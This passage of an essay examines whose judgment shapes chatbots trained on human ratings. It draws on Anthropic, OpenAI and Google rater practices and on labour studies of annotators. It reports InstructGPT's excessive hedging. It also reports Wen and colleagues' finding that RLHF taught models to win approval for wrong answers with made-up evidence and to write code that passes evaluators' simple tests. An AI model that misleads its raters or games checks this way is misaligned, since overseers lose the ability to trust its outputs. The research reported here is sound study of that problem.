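The people who write the rules also disagree about them. When the DeepMind researchers who made Sparrow tried annotating, four of them debated whether the chatbot had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind scientist, told Dzieza that the researchers met weekly to rate data again and discuss ambiguous cases, sometimes with experts in ethics or the relevant subject. In an early OpenAI project on summarizing text, the researchers agreed only 60% of the time on whether a summary was good. Raters working at home from the same rules are unlikely to resolve cases that the researchers could not.

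A rater may fill the gap without using her own opinion, by guessing what the client wants or clicking on whichever reply looks longer. One Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he ran several accounts in several countries and used ChatGPT to get through $10 tasks in minutes. When they spoke, he was having it rate another chatbot's responses on seven criteria. He said he got high marks for quality. Those ratings mostly reflected ChatGPT's judgment, though the client was presumably paying for human judgment.

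### Anthropic's workers in 2022

The best documentary support for the view is a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 162,000 comparisons from workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork. In one task, workers asked a model for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to make the model behave badly and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers wrote that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit".

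They gave several reasons. They wanted to test a training method and did not want to prescribe what the two words meant. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write as rules. And they hoped that a large, varied set of choices would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

OpenAI had screened its InstructGPT labelers partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic instead looked for people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, expecting them to be good judges of its replies too. Its researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations, but those who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because the choices were harder, so filtering by agreement might have removed some of the best workers.

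When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, and two people would reach 63% if they agreed on about a quarter of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. The researchers suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative of the data, and some of the disagreement must come from pairs that were too close to call. Even so, the workers clearly weren't just reproducing the researchers' opinions.

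A small group of workers had a great deal of influence. When Anthropic first reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If that share had held for the whole study, they would have made an average of about 6,500 choices each. Anthropic put the workers it liked best on a regular team of around 30, half from Upwork and half US-based workers from Mechanical Turk. It gave this team the most important tasks and discussed hard cases with them daily on Slack.

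On the view that workers' judgment enters the chatbot, the intuitions of two groups of workers defined help and harm for Anthropic's early assistant. Of the 28 regular workers who answered an anonymous survey, 68% were white, 89% were under 45 and 71% had a college or graduate degree. The second group, who mostly did red-teaming, was older, and 82% of the 115 who answered were white. One respondent in each group identified as Hispanic, while nearly one in five people in the United States do.

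The workers had less freedom than "as they see fit" suggests. Anthropic gave them basic instructions and, for the helpfulness task, a link to a longer page with examples. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat. Anthropic rejects replies that invent a statistic, link to a made-up website or claim that the chatbot has pets of its own. It approves of a reply that gives sound advice and suggests professional help if serious problems arise. Workers could learn from these examples how to treat a false reply, but for choosing between two truthful replies, one warm and one brisk, they were advised only to use their overall judgment and consider whether the user wanted sympathy or something practical.

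Workers did not always follow the instructions either. The longer page included a warning to view any web link with great suspicion, yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies with links that did not work. Perhaps they liked answers that looked well sourced and followed that preference instead of the client's rules. Or they may not have clicked on the links, in which case the ratings reflect how much checking people do in a paid task.

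### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic changed its method later that year. In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, it still used human choices to train helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness from written principles. Workers' intuitions about harm, which Anthropic had made an effort to collect for its April study, no longer had the same role.

Anthropic now discloses much less about its data workers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index that scores AI developers on what they disclose, gave the company no points for disclosing its main sources of human-made data, its instructions to workers, or their pay, location and protections. Anthropic had said that it used internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. The graders knew of the 2022 instructions but gave no credit for them because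 it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them. They acknowledged that it had published substantial wellbeing standards for crowd work.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its one paragraph on crowd workers confirms that people hired through data work platforms still choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. The paragraph says Anthropic uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe workplaces, but it does not give the workers' wages, countries, number or demographics. The card also says the later stages of training are aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. The 2022 study therefore cannot show whose judgment enters Claude today.

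### From the ratings to the chatbot

Even for 2022, the argument shows only that workers made their own choices and that engineers trained a model on them. It doesn't show that anything personal in those choices survived the training. If one rater likes exclamation marks and another hates them, the reward model may learn nothing about exclamation marks. It is much more likely to learn a preference shared by most raters, or by the 20 people who do most of the work.

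Anthropic's results give this view mixed support. Its largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Some of the ways individual workers differed from the researchers apparently did not carry over to the model. But the model made its worst mistakes when comparing an honest but unhelpful reply with a polished and misleading one. In the most extreme case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested Google.

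The reward model appears to have learned the workers' bias toward well-sourced answers. But Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, and they thought the reward model might have failed because it had been trained only on text written by models. A chatbot trained against a reward model also may not adopt all of its preferences. Finding out whether the workers' judgment reached the chatbot would require comparing the finished model's answers with the opinions and language of the people who rated it.

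## The view that data workers apply the client's judgment

Labor researchers who have watched annotators at work tend to doubt that the labels reflect much of the workers' own taste. The annotators they met were mostly trying to give the label the client would have given, and managers or software checked whether they had succeeded. On this view, annotation is closer to following instructions than to giving an opinion, and a chatbot trained on the labels reflects the client's judgment.

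The fullest evidence comes from two studies that Milagros Miceli co-wrote before the Data Workers' Inquiry began. Both deal mainly with images, so applying them to chatbots requires some further argument. But OpenAI's researchers described something similar in their work on InstructGPT, and guidelines that reached reporters in 2025 show companies deciding some very contentious questions for their raters.

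### The client has the final say

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that labeled images. The one in Buenos Aires paid about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighborhoods, the Argentine minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia paid about 60 freelancers per picture, all of them refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers of larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and with staff of a Berlin firm that buys labeled images.

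One client of the Sofia company wanted labels for a face recognition system. Annotators drew a box around each face in a set of snapshots and labeled its sex, age group and ethnicity, choosing from seven ethnicities that included Caucasian, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The researchers kept asking how anyone could tell from a photo whether a person was over 65. The question surprised Ali, who managed the project. He zoomed in on the area around the eyes and said everything was clear. Nobody on the team had come to him with a question. The company's founder said that when in doubt they would ask the client, and that they usually "obey everything that they say".

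The client had decided that every face belonged to one of seven groups, and an annotator could not choose two groups or none. But Ali and his colleagues decided for themselves who looked 65. The project is better evidence that the client controlled the questions than that it controlled each answer. Miceli and her co-authors put more weight on the fact that the workers found the categories obvious and no longer saw them as somebody's choice.

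In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a doubtful case asked a reviewer, who could pass the question to a team leader, then to the quality assurance department and finally to the client. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled a project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client said it was all wrong. She decided that she had been wrong all along, not that she and the client saw the images differently. She thought the correction had put the team back on track. When the researchers asked people at these companies what quality meant, most said in one way or another that it meant doing what the client expects.

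The same company once had a project with no labels to follow. A large local business that was trying out several annotation companies gave them video of a gas station and left them to work out how to classify the vehicles. The team soon agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, but got stuck on whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Some worried that they did not know what the client expected. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most and to put themselves in its place.

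In this case, the workers tried to work out how the client would judge, even though they were free to use their own judgment. They did so partly because their company wanted the contract, but they also seem to have kept the habit after the instructions no longer applied.

### Why workers comply

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) extended the research to Venezuela, where people labeled data from home for three online platforms. ("Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, practices and objects through which power works.) Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, most with workers. They also used material from the Buenos Aires company, and Elisabeth and Nati appear in both studies, so the two studies are not fully independent.

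Many of the instructions reflected an American point of view. "Foreign language" meant any language except English, and all the example mail trucks belonged to the US Postal Service. One task was to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and ambiguous, categories that made little sense to many of the Latin American workers doing it.

Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts on one of the platforms, said the examples in the instructions were simpler than the posts he received, so he had to interpret many posts himself. But the client marked answers that differed from its own as wrong. As a Latino, he saw a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, but he thought the client would not have.

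Software on the platforms enforced the expected answers in three ways. It repeated items that workers had already labeled and treated a changed answer as spam. It checked some of their answers against existing labels and counted a mismatch as an error. It also compared workers' answers with one another and treated the most common answer as correct. On two of the platforms, workers could see their accuracy score at the top of the screen. If it fell, they could lose access to a task or to their whole account, along with any earnings they had not yet withdrawn.

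The last of these checks rewards workers for agreeing with each other, whether or not the client would agree. Most of the workers knew little English and relied on Spanish guides written by more experienced colleagues, which also helped them match the majority's answers. If a guide got the client's rule wrong and enough workers followed it, the software would have accepted the wrong answers as correct.

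Workers had strong reasons to fear a ban. They earned about $20 a week on average, while the Venezuelan minimum wage was around $1 a month. Olivia, who has diabetes and pays for her own insulin, said the platform was her only source of income. One client told workers in its instructions that it valued their individual opinions, then warned a few lines later that it would ban anyone who gave low-quality responses and would not pay them. Workers could not tell from this how unusual an opinion had to be to count as low quality.

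Clients can have good reasons for wanting everyone to label data the same way. Cecilia, who worked for another platform, remembered trainers telling her to think "like a machine and not like a human". They explained that if she labeled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might learn the mistake and crash into a police car.

The researchers found their Venezuelan interviewees through Facebook and Discord groups where workers trade advice on choosing tasks and avoiding bans. People in these groups may take the rules more seriously than other workers do. The study is therefore better evidence about the instructions and software, which applied to everyone on the platforms, than about how many workers followed the instructions.

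### From images to chatbots

In both studies, the typical worker outlined objects in a picture and chose labels from a menu that the client had fixed. Some of the Venezuelan tasks were closer to the work behind chatbots. Some workers did safety labeling, sorting posts and usernames for hate or sexual content. Others chose the better of two lists of search suggestions, much as a rater compares two chatbot replies. In one task for a large social media company, workers played the part of an automated assistant. They answered users' questions from a list of facts and gave a stock apology when the list did not cover a question.

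These examples suggest that clients can direct work on text in the same way, but their control probably weakens as the work gets closer to open conversation. Software can compare a label with a stored answer, but it can't easily check a demonstration this way, because two good letters of condolence may have hardly a sentence in common. A client can test raters by including pairs of replies it has already judged, but only for a small part of the work, since it needs the raters to judge the rest. Checking raters against the majority requires several raters for each item, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one.

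Economic pressure also varies. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered an anonymous survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair, and all said they were glad to have done the task. OpenAI ran the survey, so some may have been polite. Still, none of the answers describe a situation like Olivia's, and if these labelers followed OpenAI's wishes, they probably didn't do so mainly for fear of losing their livelihood.

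### How OpenAI passed on its preferences

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to the labelers' preferences and their own, and by extension to OpenAI's. Their paper describes how the researchers' and OpenAI's preferences reached the labelers.

The researchers began by screening job candidates. They flagged texts for sensitive content and ranked several outputs per prompt, then had candidates do the same. They looked for people who agreed with them about 75% of the time on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from one to seven, hoping for an average of six. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. The researchers also asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge, because they wanted a team that could recognize offensive speech about many kinds of people.

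OpenAI then gave the labelers it hired written instructions. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, labelers were to reject an answer that called the reasons unclear, because a good answer would point out that she had not gone to jail. A labeler's opinion of Clinton should make no difference. OpenAI also told labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions might have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders, even if her own views had not changed.

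The chat room where the researchers answered labelers' questions resembles the chain of questions in Buenos Aires, but fewer people stood between the worker and the client. OpenAI screened people out before they started, while the Venezuelan platforms kept removing workers whose answers diverged.

OpenAI's researchers suspected that their instructions to labelers had helped make InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. Labelers may then have preferred cautious answers too often, and the reward model may have learned that pattern. If so, the excessive caution came partly from the client's instruction, even though the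 client did not want it and the labelers may not have liked it either.

It is less clear that the screening mattered. The separate group had not taken the screening test, but its members liked InstructGPT about as much as the training labelers did. If the screening had produced a team with unusual tastes, the unscreened group should have liked the model less. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more often than the training labelers did, about 77% of the time compared with 73%.

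In another experiment, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of those four groups 72% of the time, and those of the fifth group 70% of the time. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the labelers, which is evidence against the idea that InstructGPT picked up many individual quirks. But the labelers could have made similar choices because they followed the same instructions, or because most people like a clear answer to their question.

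The prompts were another influence. Most of those used for the comparisons came from OpenAI's customers, so neither the labelers nor the researchers alone decided what InstructGPT was trained on. For much of the project, these customers had joined through a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

OpenAI has since published its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. According to the document, the company trains its models to follow these principles, though the models do not yet fully do so and the public version may leave out some details. One stated goal is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A rater asked only to choose the better answer would probably not think of this. If the goal affects a chatbot's answers, that is because OpenAI introduced it, through raters' guidelines or in some other way.

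### Guidelines from Google, xAI and Surge AI

Guidelines that reporters obtained or learned about in 2025 deal with more controversial subjects than most of OpenAI's examples from 2022. Google uses an outsourcing company, GlobalLogic, to rate the responses of its chatbot Gemini. According to The Guardian, GlobalLogic's raters received a new rule in 2025 that the model could repeat a slur the user had written without this counting as a violation, as it had before. Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed.

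Both accounts could be accurate. A company can still prohibit hate speech after deciding that repeating a slur, for example in a translation, isn't hate speech. In either case, the raters did not make the decision. A rater who finds the word unacceptable in any context now has to accept it in these cases, so her ratings would change without any change in her opinion.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave openly political rules to the "tutors" who train its chatbot Grok. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reprints an investigation by Business Insider, which reviewed internal documents and spoke to seven current and former employees. In one training document, xAI told the tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The prompts they worked with included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. The employees described the work as carrying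 out Musk's vision of an alternative to chatbots he considers woke, such as ChatGPT.

CBS News also reported these findings, but it relied on the same investigation, so there is only one original source. That source is fairly strong because it combines documents with interviews. The documents show what xAI wanted from its tutors, but not how many tutors complied or whether Grok's answers changed as a result.

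The Surge AI documents are harder to attribute to a client. Futurism describes safety guidelines that Inc. magazine uncovered, which Surge had last updated in July 2024. The guidelines were for contractors who are hired through Surge's subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech and train models for several AI companies. They covered medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. Inc. concluded that the contractors still had to make many difficult decisions themselves.

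Business Insider found another Surge document, a spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to train Anthropic's models. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out. Surge allowed Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but banned The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said it had not known about the spreadsheet. In a statement quoted in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, it said that a vendor had created it without Anthropic's involvement. Surge declined to comment on this point.

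If Anthropic is right, the workers were following orders from someone at Surge, not from the client. That person decided that Harvard was a suitable source and The New York Times was not, and the workers had no way to tell whose decision it was. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, may want workers' creativity in the data, but his workers might have had very little choice of sources, even if they had plenty of freedom in how they wrote their answers.

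Vendors can also influence guidelines less directly. At the Buenos Aires company, managers helped the largest client draft its instructions and then explained them to the workers. Workers who believe they are applying the client's judgment may therefore be applying much of the vendor's as well.

### Where the guidelines run out

People can follow a rule mechanically only if it settles the case in front of them. xAI told its tutors that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not claim both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. A tutor reading an answer about immigration first has to decide whether both sides have merit. The instructions point her toward the company's politics, but unless xAI has ruled on that debate, she has to decide for herself or guess what xAI would decide.

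OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT leave similar gaps. They told labelers to prefer the more truthful and harmless output in most cases. Labelers could choose a more helpful output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. OpenAI did not define "much" or "slightly". For borderline cases, it suggested that labelers ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and it ended by telling them to use their best judgment, so labelers had to form their own opinions to follow the client's instructions.

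All 19 labelers who answered the survey said the instructions had made clear what they were supposed to do, yet they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. That rate is still consistent with the view that they applied the client's judgment. If each labeler chose the researchers' preferred output in 84% of pairs, and the labelers' mistakes were unrelated, two of them would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² of the pairs, or about 73%. But labelers who never thought about the researchers' wishes could also agree that often if they had similar tastes. A fairer test would give similar raters the same pairs with different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues said the exact effect of instructions needed more study.

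Frequent changes to instructions cause a different problem. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent. On one of the Venezuelan platforms, the client for an adult-image labeling task began sending videos before it had updated the rules. If a client reverses a rule halfway through and keeps all the data, half the raters' choices may favor one kind of answer and half the other. A reward model trained on that even split would learn no preference between them. The result would match neither the client's old judgment nor its new one, even though the workers had followed its instructions faithfully.

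Sometimes a client asks for a judgment that the worker isn't qualified to make. OpenAI generally told its labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that Google withdrew a similar option from GlobalLogic's raters. A rater with no medical training who has to assess an answer about cardiology can apply Google's rules on tone and format, but she can't judge the facts as a cardiologist would.

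The gas station project, where Nati's team tried to imagine what an unfamiliar company would like, is the strongest evidence that workers still defer to the client in such gaps. Anthropic's 2022 workers, who were allowed to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, may have felt less need to guess. But even a guess about the client depends on what the worker knows. For example, a rater in Caracas trying to answer like a California company has to rely on her own idea of what Californians are like.

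Feedback can make such guesses more accurate. The client told Elisabeth's team which mistakes they had made so they could do better next time. Juan, one of the Venezuelan workers, lost his account even though, he said, his accuracy was high. He did not ask why, because he believed asking questions could also get him banned.

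## The view that pace, pay and supervision shape the ratings

A rater with half an hour to assess an answer about heart medication can look up the dose. If her employer halves the time, she may only be able to check that the answer reads well and sounds careful. She could easily give a different rating, even though her standards and the client's guidelines have not changed. On this view, a rating made in ten minutes by someone who is not allowed to skip the task and fears losing the job reflects those conditions as well as a judgment.

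*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists two ways this can happen. Raters who are short of time tend to rely on rules of thumb and surface features, and raters who are unsure but have to enter an answer may record a preference they don't have. Forced guesses probably add noise, which engineers can reduce by collecting more ratings. Shared rules of thumb are worse, because if most hurried raters favor the answer that looks better organized, collecting more ratings will only repeat that bias.

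### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

The fullest accounts come from GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary whose workers rate Gemini's responses. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that the company started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", most of whom had master's degrees or doctorates. By January 2025 it had about 1,800 raters in the United States, and a few months later about 1,400.

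The Guardian interviewed ten of these workers for a September 2025 article, which reported that the time for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. One contractor who checked facts for Google projects had five minutes per task, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. She said she felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

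Google had let raters skip prompts for which they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics, but it withdrew that option. Under the December 2024 replacement, quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the rest. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

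Google said the change need not make Gemini less accurate, because raters also assess things like style and format. That is reasonable if the rating form scores format and accuracy separately. But if a rater has to give one overall score, the better-formatted answer has an advantage whenever she doesn't understand the subject, and anyone who doesn't read her note can't tell her score from an expert's.

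When raters disagreed about an answer, GlobalLogic held meetings to settle the rating. One rater told The Guardian that the more domineering person won. Discussion can improve a rating if one person has noticed an error that the other missed, but the record shows agreement whether the other person was persuaded or just gave in. OpenAI's 73% agreement rate for its InstructGPT labelers was informative because it included their disagreements. A rate calculated after meetings like GlobalLogic's would be close to 100% no matter how doubtful the answers were.

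A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected 97% accuracy but provided almost no training, and that the written guidance did not cover the range of AI responses that came up. "Accuracy" presumably meant agreement with a reviewer or a stored answer. That target is demanding but possible for dates and figures, but it's hard to see how anyone judging independently could reach it for tone or helpfulness. Two raters who each matched the reviewer 97% of the time would agree with each other at least 94% of the time, far more often than the InstructGPT labelers did. A rater with that target has good reason to study the reviewer's habits. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's content moderators had the same target and were not allowed to ask each other too many questions.

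Raters also feared losing their jobs. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. Rachael Sawyer, who worked there through a staffing agency, said people found out when their logins failed on a Monday morning. WIRED later reported that more than 200 others had lost their jobs within about two months, according to *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* (Outlook Business). A contractor recalled a manager of Google rating projects telling workers to get their times down or they would have no job, because the company had not yet won the project. Eidelson (2025) reported in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* that the union alleges GlobalLogic fired a rater for starting conversations about pay.

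If a manager sees how long every task takes but only a sample of the mistakes, a nervous rater is safer working quickly than taking the time to be accurate. Fear could still make some people more careful.

Pay differed widely for the same kind of work. WIRED found that super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while people who joined later through other contractors earned $18 to $22. Nobody has shown that the lower-paid raters gave worse ratings. GlobalLogic could test this fairly easily by having both groups rate the same answers, though it would have to allow for differences in experience.

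The people who described these conditions are a small part of the workforce, and several were organizing a union, which gave them a reason to emphasize the worst. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. But the change to the skipping rule appears in written guidance, and workers at other vendors had made similar complaints before. Raters who reviewed Bard, Gemini's predecessor, for Appen and Accenture told Bloomberg they worked very fast for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

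### Google's reply

Google told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems are working. It gave The Guardian a similar answer, calling the ratings one of many data points. Google told Eidelson that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for the working conditions.

If the statement is accurate, GlobalLogic's ratings aren't used to train a reward model, but they could still influence what Google builds. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs the same query through two versions of its algorithm and shows the results side by side for Gill to rank by how well they meet the user's needs. If Google tends to release the version that raters prefer, their preferences affect the product even though no model is trained on them.

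Suppose Google tests two versions of a chatbot that are equally accurate, but one formats its answers more neatly than the other. Hurried raters choose the neater version in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If they had no real preference, chance would produce a lead that large only about once in 600 tests, so the engineers would reasonably conclude that the neater version was better. Ten thousand comparisons would make them more confident. If they make many decisions this way, the chatbot's answers will become neater but no more accurate.

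Among its other data points, Google mentioned a new benchmark, FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers agree with the information supplied and are detailed enough. Such a benchmark could show that a neater version had become less accurate, but it would help less if the raters' haste affected their judgments of tone, which have no correct answer to check against.

Google's statement also covers only ratings, but GlobalLogic's workers did more than rate responses. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, told Fraizer that he often rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. Sawyer worked on a project that trained Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content. If Google used the rewritten responses as demonstrations, mistakes made in a hurry could have entered the training data directly.

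### Time limits and scores at other companies

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and earned a median of $15 an hour. Sixty-nine percent had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those workers thought the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

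More than 60% of the raters had escalated or skipped tasks because of the time estimates, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping saves a rater from having to guess, but long or difficult items may then go to people who are less careful or who can't afford to skip paid work.

About 83% said that at least once a month they received tasks they were not adequately trained for (the report's summary gives 87%). Only 14% found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Almost a third had been suspended at some point, usually without pay.

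The interviews show more precisely how pay could affect a label. A Telus worker had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long, and was not paid for any extra time. Someone in that position has to label a long video without watching most of it. A worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and received nothing if it did not. After an hour and fifty minutes, the worker has a strong incentive to count a borderline answer as misbehavior. These conditions push every worker on this task toward making the model look worse than it is.

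Clients sometimes set the pace themselves. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who worked for a leading AI lab through a broker. The client sharply reduced the time for each task and did not pay for work that ran over.

People with complaints may have been more likely to answer, because the union and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks and tested the questions on union members first. The sample includes content writers and safety evaluators as well as chatbot raters. The percentages may therefore not hold for the whole industry.

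In Kenya, software often supervises the workers. *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (AlgorithmWatch, 2026) draws on a confidential survey sent through Telegram and WhatsApp groups. It gives neither the number of respondents nor any percentages, so it is best read as a set of interviews. Workers described scores for speed, accuracy and idle time that helped determine their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. One former moderator, Vivian, said that even disagreeing with an automated quality assessment could cost a worker money.

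Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to assess posts about the war there. It was often unclear whether a post was hate speech or news, but the software made him choose one quickly, and the difficult posts lowered his scores and bonuses. He probably knew more about those posts than anyone who might have checked his work. If a moderator like him picks the answer the software is likely to accept, the client loses the benefit of that knowledge.

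WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed only 57 Kenyan data workers. Six in ten found their work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. In the previous month, women had earned about 21,800 shillings from their main employer or platform, and men about 26,100 (around $200). WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association ran the survey just as Sama was dismissing more than 1,000 people after Meta ended its contract, which probably raised the number who were worried. One dismissed worker told Arends (*How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, 2026) that Meta's software had recorded everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks.

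Social media moderators in Kenya had even less time than GlobalLogic's raters. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers* reports that employers cut the moderators' time per item from 70 seconds to 50, however long the item was. But their experience is only indirect evidence about preference data.

### Does haste change the answers?

All of these workers could be right about their conditions even if those conditions do little harm to the data. An experienced rater may need only 10 minutes for a task that took her 30 when she started. To measure the effect of time limits, a vendor could give raters the same pairs of answers, randomly assign each rater a short or a long limit, and compare their choices with those of experts who had no limit. It could then train a separate reward model on each group's choices. No vendor or AI developer appears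 to have published such an experiment.

Research on other kinds of annotation gives some reason to expect that working conditions affect the ratings. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, cites studies in which strict viewing-time limits lowered performance and long sessions without breaks made people's answers vary more. It also criticizes paying a flat rate per item, which leaves careful workers with very low hourly earnings and so encourages speed.

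A 2026 experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested how well people judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. Participants with enough time did better on all three than those in a hurry. Among those with enough time, people who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness and those without one scored 44%, though the researchers advise caution about differences this small. The participants were not paid raters, but the result suggests that extra time helps less if people let a chatbot do the checking, as the Kenyan annotator did when he had ChatGPT do his rating.

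### Wrong answers that won approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to those of chatbot raters. They asked people to judge a model's answers under a time limit, both before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 evaluators on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each question had two possible answers and came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose an answer and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide whether it was right, though reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15. Ten computer science and engineering students each had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for a correct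 judgment than for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to try.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with its own reward model. One reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. The other learned from people who judged answers to similar questions with no time limit. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were correct only slightly more often. The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong answer.

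| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The time limits were the same before and after training, so they can't by themselves explain the increase. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they hadn't become lazier either. The model had become better at producing wrong answers that looked right. Its arguments contained more convincing made-up evidence and supported one answer throughout, while the original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other.

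The programming task shows how training can teach a model to exploit a rater's shortcut. In a trial run, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators tested each program with about 2.4 simple cases on average, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but the evaluator caught the mistake only in the original's. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests even more.

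A rater with fifteen minutes per response probably takes shortcuts too, such as checking two facts out of ten. A model trained on her ratings could learn to get the easily checked facts right without improving on the others. The study gave nobody extra time to judge the answers, so it doesn't show how much a longer deadline would have helped. The second row of the table suggests that time alone would not solve the problem, because that reward model had learned from people who were not in a hurry, and the increase was about as large. A model trained on correctness itself misled people far less often, but developers can't train that way on the many questions that have no answer key.

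### Strain as a source of bias

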